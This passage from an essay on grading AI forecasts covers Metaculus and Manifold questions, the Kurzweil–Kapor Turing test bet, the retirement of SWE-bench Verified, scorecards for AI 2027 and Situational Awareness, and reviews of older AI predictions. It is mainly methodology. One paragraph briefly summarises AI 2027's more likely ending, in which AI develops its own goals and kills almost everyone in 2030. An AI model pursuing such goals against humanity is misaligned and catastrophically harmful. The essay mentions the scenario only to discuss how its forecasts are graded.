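The Metaculus question could still be resolved by a similar test, because its wording allows an "equivalent" one. But the post couldn't establish how much the judges and the human participants knew about each other, which affects how hard the test is. Luck also matters, since a perfect imitator with a 50% chance of fooling each judge would fool at least two out of four only 69% of the time.

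A larger problem is that developers have little reason to enter such a test, because an AI might have to hide knowledge that most people lack, such as Norway's exact population. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) notes that researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. So the question might resolve late because nobody held the test, even if an AI could have passed it. Forecasters who predicted such an AI would then look too optimistic.

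A related Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), had no such flexibility. It opened about two years after the last contest, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous just over a month later, so none of its five forecasters received a score. The literal answer was "never", because the prize no longer existed. But scoring forecasters against that answer would have penalised them for what they expected of AI, when their mistake was not noticing that the contest had ended.

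Metaculus has since opened a question that doesn't name a prize, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022). In October 2025, the estimate was May 2029.

### A bet with its own committee

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Turing left many details of the test open, so *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer passes a trial if at least two judges take it for human and its median rank for humanness is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

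A committee of three fills in the details. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, take one seat each and choose a neutral third member together. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, appoints someone. The general rules can change only if they turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. The rules also define a human as someone without the machine or genetic enhancements that people might have by 2029.

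Even these rules don't specify how many trials the computer must pass, only that there must be at least three. Suppose the computer is so convincing that the judges can only rank the candidates at random. The rules count ties in its favour, so it would pass the ranking test in 56% of trials. If it always passed the other test, its chance of winning the bet would be 92% if it had to pass only one of three trials, 59% if it had to pass two, and 18% if it had to pass all three. The committee could therefore decide the bet by choosing that number, so it should choose before seeing any results.

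AI has already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people talked for five minutes with another person and an AI at the same time, and they chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. That doesn't settle the bet, because the bet's judges have two hours and so many more chances to find a weakness.

Kurzweil has so far resisted claiming an easy win. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he didn't accept the result and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The bet has three years left. In October 2025, forecasters gave an 85% chance to *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a Metaculus question about the bet. In July 2025, traders gave Kurzweil a 60% chance in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil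 win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. That market resolves in his favour only if the foundation announces that he won. The wording may explain some of the gap, because an AI could be good enough without the foundation declaring a winner.

### When the measure works but its meaning has changed

*AI 2027* described a public model of late 2025 trained with 10²⁷ operations, 50 times as many as GPT-4. Forecasters often use training compute as a rough guide to ability, since larger training runs used to produce better models. But *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

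If developers get most of their gains from test-time compute, a forecast about training compute can still be tested, provided somebody can estimate the figure, but it tells us less about what AI can do. A forecaster could be right about every training run and badly wrong about ability. A judge should score the compute forecast as usual but not treat it as a forecast of ability, unless the forecaster explicitly connected the two, as Cotra did in Biological Anchors.

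The meaning of "AGI" can shift in a similar way. Osher Lifelong Learning Institute's *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence* advertises a talk by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, who argues that AGI already exists by reasonable standards, including Turing's. The announcement acknowledges that many experts disagree. Someone who predicted only "AGI by 2030" could claim success now or wait for a more impressive machine, so we can't score the prediction unless we know what they meant by "AGI" at the time.

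### Who gains from discretion?

Judging a forecast by the exact wording of its question leaves the judge the least discretion, but it favours people who read the fine print, sometimes at the expense of those who understood the subject. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that Metaculus's more demanding AGI question would resolve because of a system that wasn't really AGI. The worry is reasonable, though the market had only seven traders and its creator will decide what counts as AGI.

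Following the spirit of a forecast avoids that problem but gives the judge much more power, and even experts can disagree about simpler matters, such as whether a test problem is fair. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed every problem to remove unfair ones. In the later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems and rejected 82 that the first panel had accepted. The comparison is a little unfair to the first panel, because the second reviewed only problems that an AI had struggled with and could learn from the AI's failures.

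Whoever chooses a substitute measure gains some power over how old forecasts are judged. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, since contaminated scores can make its rivals look better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to that benchmark too, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. But OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that about 30% of the new benchmark's 731 tasks were broken too. The strategic explanation is less convincing because OpenAI was willing to criticise its own choice. Still, anyone who had converted old forecasts to SWE-bench Pro would have had to start again.

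That audit also shows roughly how often judges agree. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. The two groups therefore disagreed on at least 49 tasks and agreed on at most 83%. Their answers about the kind of fault overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own view, so fully independent judges might have agreed less often. Judges would probably disagree more about whether a machine is AGI than about whether a software test is fair.

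Annulling forecasts may bias the results. People often retire a benchmark because AI has become too good at it, so annulling forecasts on retired benchmarks tends to discard more hits than misses for anyone who predicted high scores. Suppose a forecaster gives a score a 60% chance of passing a threshold, and the judge annuls half of the hits but a tenth of the misses. By the formula given earlier for discarded forecasts, the forecaster does best under the Brier score by saying 45%. A judge can reduce this bias by refusing to annul a question once a valid score has passed the threshold.

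A panel works best when it has the power to choose between these options and nobody on it gains from the answer. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left the decision to agreement among industry experts, and one trader refused to bet on those terms because they thought such experts were biased. On Kurzweil and Kapor's committee, the two partisan members will probably vote against each other, leaving the neutral member to decide. That is better than letting either bettor decide, but it still relies on one person's judgment.

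A forecast that has already been made should be judged by its literal wording if the measure it named was sound when the forecast came due. If the measure wasn't sound, a substitute test is fair when enough AI systems have taken both tests to give a stable conversion between their scores. Otherwise, a panel can consider what the forecaster meant, and should annul the question if its members can't agree.

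### Writing questions that survive

Questions based on regular data, such as weather and stock prices, rarely need these remedies. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that earlier attempts to generate questions automatically relied on such data. These sources are dependable, but they limit what anyone can ask, and no equally dependable source exists for the abilities of AI.

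A forecaster who uses a benchmark should name the exact version, the number of tasks, and how many attempts and how much computing power the AI may use for each task. Someone should keep a private copy of the test so that a judge doesn't have to reconstruct it from old web pages. If nobody is likely to run the test without being paid, the question should also specify who will pay. Kurzweil and Kapor did this for trial sessions held before 2029, requiring whoever asks for a session to fund it.

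The question also needs a rule for when the measure no longer applies. For OSWorld, the rule might have been to use the original test unless its developers withdrew it before the forecast fell due. If they did, the judge would use its official successor and adjust the 65% target by the median difference in score among at least ten agents that had taken both tests. If fewer than ten had, three people with no stake in the result would decide how to convert the target before seeing any scores achieved after the forecast was made.

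Forecasters can also state that a forecast applies only if the quantity is still measured the same way, and give a separate probability that it will be. Someone forecasting METR's time horizon for the end of 2027 might add that there is a 40% chance METR will have replaced its current tasks by then.

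## How can a forecast be graded before its date arrives?

People can start checking a forecast long before its final date if it includes dated intermediate steps. AI 2027, published in April 2025, has many such steps. It is a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, with numerical forecasts of things like benchmark scores and revenue.

Lifland summarizes the story in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By early 2026, AI software is improving 1.5 times as fast as it would with humans working alone, and by early 2027 AI has nearly automated coding. AI then does more and more of the research, and by the end of 2027 it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In the one the authors thought more likely, the United States and China keep racing, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down for a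 few months and makes its AI safe.

The most important predictions are for 2027 and later, so nobody can grade them yet. But the predictions for 2025 can be graded, and the authors have used them to estimate how far off schedule the whole scenario is.

### A pace instead of a pass or fail

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario. A "pace of progress" of 1 means that reality is keeping up, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. A simple version of the calculation is:

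pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level ÷ time reality takes to reach it

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out at the start of April 2025. In the scenario, the leading AI company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. Counting to the middle of June and the start of October, progress took 6 months instead of 2.5, so its pace was 2.5 ÷ 6, or 0.42 times the scenario's. The scenario doesn't give a day in June, so any figure from 0.33 to 0.5 would be defensible. AI 2027's authors calculated 0.44.

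Other measures did better. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, though the authors doubted that any leading company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, which was released in February 2025. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well short of the predicted 85%. Overall, the authors put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added a note raising this estimate to about 75%, based on later data.

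Dividing a forecast's timeline by the pace of progress also gives new dates. In the scenario, the "takeoff" from full automation of coding to superintelligence fills 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months and end after 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the same dates. They then moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

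The simple calculation assumes that reality stays at the same fraction of the scenario's speed, which is a strong assumption when the scenario's progress accelerates. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update shows how much such dates can depend on the assumed growth rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was multiplying the productivity of programmers at AI companies by 2, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. He assumed that the multiplier's excess over 1 doubles every five months, so going from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which he derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months. A few months of data can't reliably distinguish between those rates.

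### How the grader's choices move the grade

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute or benchmarks, and then combined the categories. Depending on the details, this gives 58–66%. If they had combined the 15 predictions directly, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The table uses the simple calculation above to show how this choice affects the estimated start of the takeoff.

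| How the predictions are combined | Pace | Takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 |
| The authors' headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

A footnote to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains why the 15 predictions were not weighted equally. Seven were about compute, so equal weighting would have given compute nearly half the total. The authors think compute is less central because their main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of it, and they can measure AI's abilities more directly. This reasoning is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if they had published the weights with the scenario rather than with the results.

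The measured pace of progress also depends on the starting score. Lifland and Kokotajlo took the best SWE-bench Verified score at publication to be 72%, which means that AI gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points by mid-2025, or 19%. *tdko's Shortform*, on LessWrong, put the starting score at about 64%, which would mean that AI gained 10.5 of 21 points, or half. The two starting scores probably reflect different rules about which test runs count. Using the lower one more than doubles the measured pace, although the final score falls short of the predicted 85% by the same amount either way.

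The biggest disagreement is about coding time horizons, measured here by the length of task an AI completes 80% of the time. AI 2027's published graph of expected time horizon growth showed a mistaken curve that didn't match the forecast's model. Progress in 2025 was 0.66 times as fast as that curve and 1.04 times as fast as a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario.

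Which figure is fair depends on what we are grading. Some readers relied on the mistaken graph. In August 2025, tdko noted that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve showed four hours by the end of the year, and called this strong evidence against the model's prediction of ever-faster growth. That was a reasonable conclusion from the graph, but much of the gap came from a drawing error. The published forecast should get 0.66, because forecasters are responsible for what they publish. The 1.04 figure is more relevant to whether the model is still useful, although the authors calculated it after the fact and adjusted for METR's change of tasks.

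The authors also changed the set of predictions for their August update, dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions as out of date. This removed the SWE-bench miss from the average, along with some compute forecasts that had probably done well. They now put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on what they include and how they combine it. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but we can't attribute the whole rise since February to faster progress. Measuring how much the pace changed would require grading the same predictions in the same way both times.

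### Behind on one measure and ahead on another

Someone with no connection to the authors has been tracking 53 of the scenario's predictions. By spring 2026, the tracker listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The 27 that were confirmed, ahead or on track made up 51% of all 53 predictions, 61% of the 44 that were testable, and 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. None of these percentages is comparable with the authors' 65%, which measures how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. At 65% of the predicted pace, every prediction could still come true, but late.

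The tracker's creator noticed that many of the predicted capabilities were arriving late, while some of the predicted risks were arriving early. For example, an AI in the scenario becomes very good at hacking in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws on its own.

A scenario puts many different things on one timetable. AI 2027 includes guesses about how good AI would be at coding tests when it became good at hacking, and how much revenue it would be earning by then. If those guesses are wrong, some predictions will come true early and others late, even if the scenario is right about the overall speed of AI progress.

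The clearest case is AI's effect on AI research, usually called "uplift". The blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and noted that the authors had graded it at only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that this was mostly because they had overestimated uplift at the start.

Suppose that in a scenario, AI makes research 10% faster in April and 20% faster by December, but we later learn that the real figures were 0% and 10%. The real speedup in December only matches the scenario's figure for April, so measured from that figure there has been no progress. But the real speedup rose by 10 percentage points between April and December, exactly as predicted, so the scenario had the right rate of progress even though its levels were too high.

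The harsh grade seems fair as a measure of accuracy, because AI 2027 gave the wrong level. It is less useful for predicting what comes next. Kokotajlo and Lifland also had little evidence to work from, since they wrote AI 2027 before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

By November 2026, a closely related measure, the speed-up from AI, was ahead of the scenario's schedule. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That is about what we get by attributing 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 = 1.74. The scenario doesn't reach that speed-up until five months later, so events had covered 24 months of the scenario in 19 months, or 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

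This lead isn't very secure. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4-fold if models from other companies are included. At 1.4-fold, the same calculation would attribute only a 1.3-fold speed-up to AI, and the lead might disappear. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the assessment.

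Only some of the change from 17% to ahead of schedule reflects real growth in uplift between February and November. The rest comes from better information and a different measure. The February grade was based on the authors' own guess about AI's effect on software research at the end of 2025, while the November grade used an outside estimate of AI's effect on all progress at one company.

The grade for valuation changed just as quickly. In February the authors graded it at 44%. A few months later, Lifland wrote that valuations were close to the $1 trillion the scenario gave for April 2026, so this prediction was about on trend. A company's official valuation usually stays the same until investors buy more shares and then jumps, so its measured pace depends heavily on when someone checks.

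Within 15 months, careful people with evidence had described the scenario as clearly too fast, as running at two-thirds speed, and as five months too slow on one important measure. Anyone giving an early verdict should at least state which measure they used and when they took it, because a single word like "behind" will soon be out of date and was probably never true of every part of the scenario.

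### Authors who grade themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo have an interest in AI 2027 looking accurate, but their headline method gave it a lower grade than the simple mean would have. They also kept the 17% for uplift, although Kokotajlo thought it "arguably" unfair, and counted a prediction about public interest in AI as their biggest error, though they wondered whether the survey they had chosen was a bad measure of it.

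A lower grade partly suited their interests, though, because by February 2026 both men had moved their own forecasts well beyond 2027, and a pace of 65% fitted their new dates better than 84% would have.

The scenario's descriptions in words leave more room for generous grading. Its AI could offer substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons, and the authors graded this as seemingly on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety levels for biology. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader objected that Anthropic had only said it couldn't rule out the need for the stricter level, which is a much weaker claim than finding that its AI could really help. Another reader had understood the scenario to say that companies would keep their best models secret for months, whereas customers now seemed to get them within weeks. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had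 forgotten to mention it.

Outside graders have biases too, and they may know less about what the authors meant. The most useful thing about the authors' grading is that they published their predictions and rulings in a spreadsheet, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can try others.

### A scenario is not a median forecast

The authors never expected the world to keep up with the scenario on average, though many people read a pace below 100% as a failure. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. By publication that median had moved later, and shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. They kept 2027 because all of them still considered it one of the most likely years.

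Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The scenario puts its arrival in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in about March 2028. In February 2026, progress was therefore well behind the scenario, but if that pace held, a superhuman coder would arrive about two years before Lifland's median. Judging him by the headline grade would wrongly make him look too optimistic about the speed of AI.

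A detailed story is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. Lifland says the authors had to choose specific details that they considered unlikely. For example, they gave roughly a 10–20% chance to the goals that the AI in their story develops. An error in that detail will hardly count against them, but they will deserve a lot of credit if it turns out to be right.

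Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve this. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A story written that way would never include the event, because in any month it is more likely not to happen. Yet it has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. A realistic story therefore needs some surprises, even though most of them won't happen. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably had too few.

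A judge can't give a story like this a Brier score unless its claims come with probabilities. It is reasonable to ask whether the main developments are happening in roughly the right order and at roughly the right speed, but not to count every wrong detail as a miss.

The opposite problem is that some predictions were too easy. AI 2027 says that OpenBrain has a written document of goals and rules for its models. The authors marked this as true but admitted that it was already true of real companies when AI 2027 came out, calling it "an easy one". A scenario with enough such claims could get a high grade even if its authors knew nothing about the future.

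One remedy is to compare AI 2027's forecasts with other people's answers to similar questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The real score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. So AI 2027's overestimate on SWE-bench was a common mistake, while its revenue forecast was better than most. The AI Futures Project helped write Epoch's analysis, so the analysis isn't fully independent, but the forecasts it uses came from other people.

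### Two other forecasts part of the way through

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main claims.

| Claim | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
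| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards trillions of dollars | On track |
| Open-source AI fades, and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

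This approach avoids some of the problems with a single percentage, such as averaging the claims about investment with the claim about AGI and concluding that the essay is 75% right. The scorecard also specifies what would change a grade. For example, the verdict on open-source AI would return to "open" if the gap between open and private models exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row.

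The claim about effective compute may be the most impressive. Aschenbrenner expected half an order of magnitude a year from more computing power and another half from better algorithms, which together make tenfold growth a year. That is close to Scott Alexander's later estimate of 10.7-fold and far above the rate in Cotra's Biological Anchors, though Aschenbrenner had four more years of data. According to the scorecard, a 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle found that individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude above or below Aschenbrenner's trend. At tenfold growth a year, that is up to six months early or late, so the audit couldn't have detected a small delay.

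The other grades involve more judgment. The scorecard counts AI as on track to outperform graduates partly because a model scored about 80% on SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI later judged about 30% of that benchmark's tasks to be broken. The "wrong" verdict depends on how we read the essay. Its defenders can say that the very best models are still private. The scorecard rejects this reading because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding AI secrets depends on the broader claim that rivals won't have anything nearly as good. A reader replied that open models were still far enough behind for the private companies' lead to matter.

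A scorecard's result depends on which claims it grades, as the essay's revenue forecast shows. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. The scorecard mentions this shortfall but leaves it out of the eight grades. Counting it as a miss would have raised the number of wrong predictions from one to two. Its author also acknowledges that the most concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard will tend to neglect vaguer claims about strategy that may matter more.

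Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, and most of its dates had passed by the time AI 2027 appeared. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't check the date might take the 2021 scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Kokotajlo has since acknowledged one error, saying that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

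This is better evidence than a pace multiplier, since Alexander could compare the scenario with events that had already happened. But he co-wrote AI 2027 and was introducing his new project, and he gave an overall impression without counting hits and misses. The 2021 scenario also ended before the hardest part. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, which became AI 2027. Getting the years of steady improvement right doesn't show that he is right about a takeoff. A reader of Second Thoughts made the same complaint about AI 2027, arguing that it tells two stories and that being right about the ordinary years before 2027 doesn't support the sudden change afterwards.

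### When today's forecasts stand in for the truth

People sometimes grade a forecast whose date is still far away against what well-informed people now expect, as when they call Cotra's 2050 forecast a miss. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard does this more cautiously. It reports that experts' median dates for AGI have moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, and that "the whole distribution has been moving toward [Aschenbrenner]".

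We can work out what such a grade measures. Suppose somebody once gave an event probability q, and people now give it probability r. If r is correct, the old forecast's expected Brier score is:

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so ranking old forecasts by this score gives the same order as ranking them by how close they are to current opinion.

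Imagine that one forecaster had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and another had given it 10%.

| Old forecast | Expected score if people now say 20% | Expected score if people now say 50% | Real score if it happens | Real score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

When current opinion moves from 20% to 50%, the second forecaster goes from winning to losing, although the question hasn't resolved. Opinion shifted in a similar way in 2026. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of this AI was the end of 2028, and his colleagues expected it later. By November, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

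Grades of this kind have some value. Later forecasters have more evidence, and if their probabilities are well calibrated, the expected score will match the real one on average. But we don't yet know whether they are well calibrated, and they are likely to share errors because they read the same benchmark results and often each other's forecasts.

Current opinion can also change when nothing in the world has. Mowshowitz thought that many people who revised their views in November were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving. If he is right, an old forecast of fast progress looked worse in October than it should have, because it was being compared with opinions that lagged behind the evidence. He also worried that some people were now overreacting, which would make the same forecast look too good today.

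In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an automated coder one month earlier because events seemed to be moving at 75% of the speed AI 2027 predicted. Grading AI 2027 by its closeness to his latest forecast would therefore be partly circular, because he used AI 2027 to update that forecast.

Measurements taken before the deadline are more useful when rival views predict different results. Second Thoughts argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a slower, more complicated path don't disagree much about what will happen before very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that there would be evidence before then, though it would need careful interpretation. Suppose the explosive view gave a 50% chance to a pace of between 60% and 90% in 2025, and the slower view gave it 40%. If the measured pace fell in that range, someone who started at 50% on the explosive view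 should move only to 56%. If the two views had given 50% and 10%, the same result should move them to 83%.

A useful interim grade also needs a forecast from people who disagree, made before the results come in. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed the measures they would follow during 2026, including time horizons, revenue and valuations. They guessed that by the end of the year it would still be hard to be confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

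## What have reviews of past AI predictions found?

People have been giving dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Researchers have checked several large sets of predictions. Their results depend a good deal on how they treated predictions that came true late, vague wording, and events nobody expected.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. If the predictor had named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and if the predictor had given a range, he used its midpoint. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI somewhat weaker or stronger than a human, because there were about as many of each.

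The predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, with 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. They found little support for the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

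AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and amateurs rested on a spreadsheet mistake. They had read one column as showing who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had arrived at a date, for example from a model or from expert intuition. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both the expert and amateur groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictors' occupations.

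| Predictors | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups did differ, although each is small. The table can't show which was right. People who work on AGI may know more about it, but people who expect it soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

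The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. By 2012, only predicted dates for human-level AI that were too early could have been proved wrong, because human-level AI had not yet arrived. The date meant by "in about twenty years" also depends on when the prediction was made. In 1960 it meant 1980, which was badly wrong, but in 2010 it meant 2030, which is close to what many forecasters now expect.

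Armstrong and Sotala counted every prediction whose date had passed as a failure, whatever had happened in between. Most of the failed predictions came before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when funding dried up. Funders cut back largely because AI had disappointed them, so a defender who blames the lack of money is still relying on the slow progress that the predictors failed to foresee.

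### Dates worked out from computing power

Moravec's calculation, described earlier, was right about supercomputers but wrong that human-level AI would arrive with them by about 2010. By 1999 he had moved his date to about 2040. The thirty-year revision exaggerates how much he changed his mind, because the new date was for robots that people could buy, while the old one was for a supercomputer. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, his first date will have been too early and his revised date about 10 years too late.

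Kurzweil's errors may turn out to be the reverse of Moravec's. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in that year's money would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. A critic's blog post, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), compared this with a desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, about 1,800 times fewer. The comparison is a little harsh, because graphics cards would have come closer. Still, closing an 1,800-fold gap takes nearly eleven doublings, which is about 11 years if computers double in speed every year and 27 years at the rate Cotra assumed for computing prices. Yet his prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 looks quite plausible today.

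Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, also relied on the growth of computing power, but he made his forecast easier to score. In 2011 he gave a full probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. A log-normal distribution with those figures has a median of about 2027, which puts more than half the probability after 2025, so the passing of that year doesn't show that his forecast was wrong.

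### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains enough predictions for specific years that Armstrong could organise a proper assessment of them. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers rated 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group recruited through a volunteering website also rated them. Later, 34 volunteers rated 105 predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals.

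| Predictions and judges | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, the separate group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil rated his own record for 2009 far higher. By one count he got 102 out of 108 predictions right, and by another 127 out of 147. He and Armstrong divided the book into predictions differently, which can change the score a lot. For example, Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the prediction about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. That gives Kurzweil 50%, but a judge who treated the passage as one prediction would give him zero.

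Splitting a forecast into separate predictions can also make a record look worse. If several predictions depend on one technology, such as glasses that project images into the eye, they will all fail if that technology arrives late. Several of the worst failures for 2019 shared a technology in this way, including the prediction that phone calls would routinely show a three-dimensional image of the other person.

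*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* had an unusually clear rule about changed circumstances, telling volunteers to "ignore any recent effects of COVID-19". They received this instruction in the spring of 2020, just after the pandemic had sent people home. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but had suddenly become true. Counting those two predictions as true would have added only about two percentage points to his score. But the rule was right, because judges who wouldn't excuse a failed prediction on account of the pandemic shouldn't credit one that came true only because of it.

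The volunteers also had to apply dates strictly. Some readers thought this unfair to Kurzweil, since many of his predictions came true a few years late. One pointed out that speech recognition and machine translation good enough for ordinary conversation arrived only shortly before 2020. But ignoring lateness would make the score a weak test. Most of his predictions describe technologies that will stay in use once they arrive, so his score could rise over time but hardly fall. It would be more informative to check whether his predictions come true ten years late or take twice as long as he expected. In the second case, most of the predictions for 2019 would come true only around 2039.

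### Forecasts that nobody can score

Kurzweil's predictions were at least specific enough to argue about. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy describes trying to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He looked for past forecasts to check and commissioned a new study of them, but learned little from the search or the study.

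Vague wording was the most obvious problem. In 1964, forecasters said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A chess computer might count as one, and so might a program that only does well on IQ tests. They also expected a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That forecast could have come true with the early internet or only much later, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

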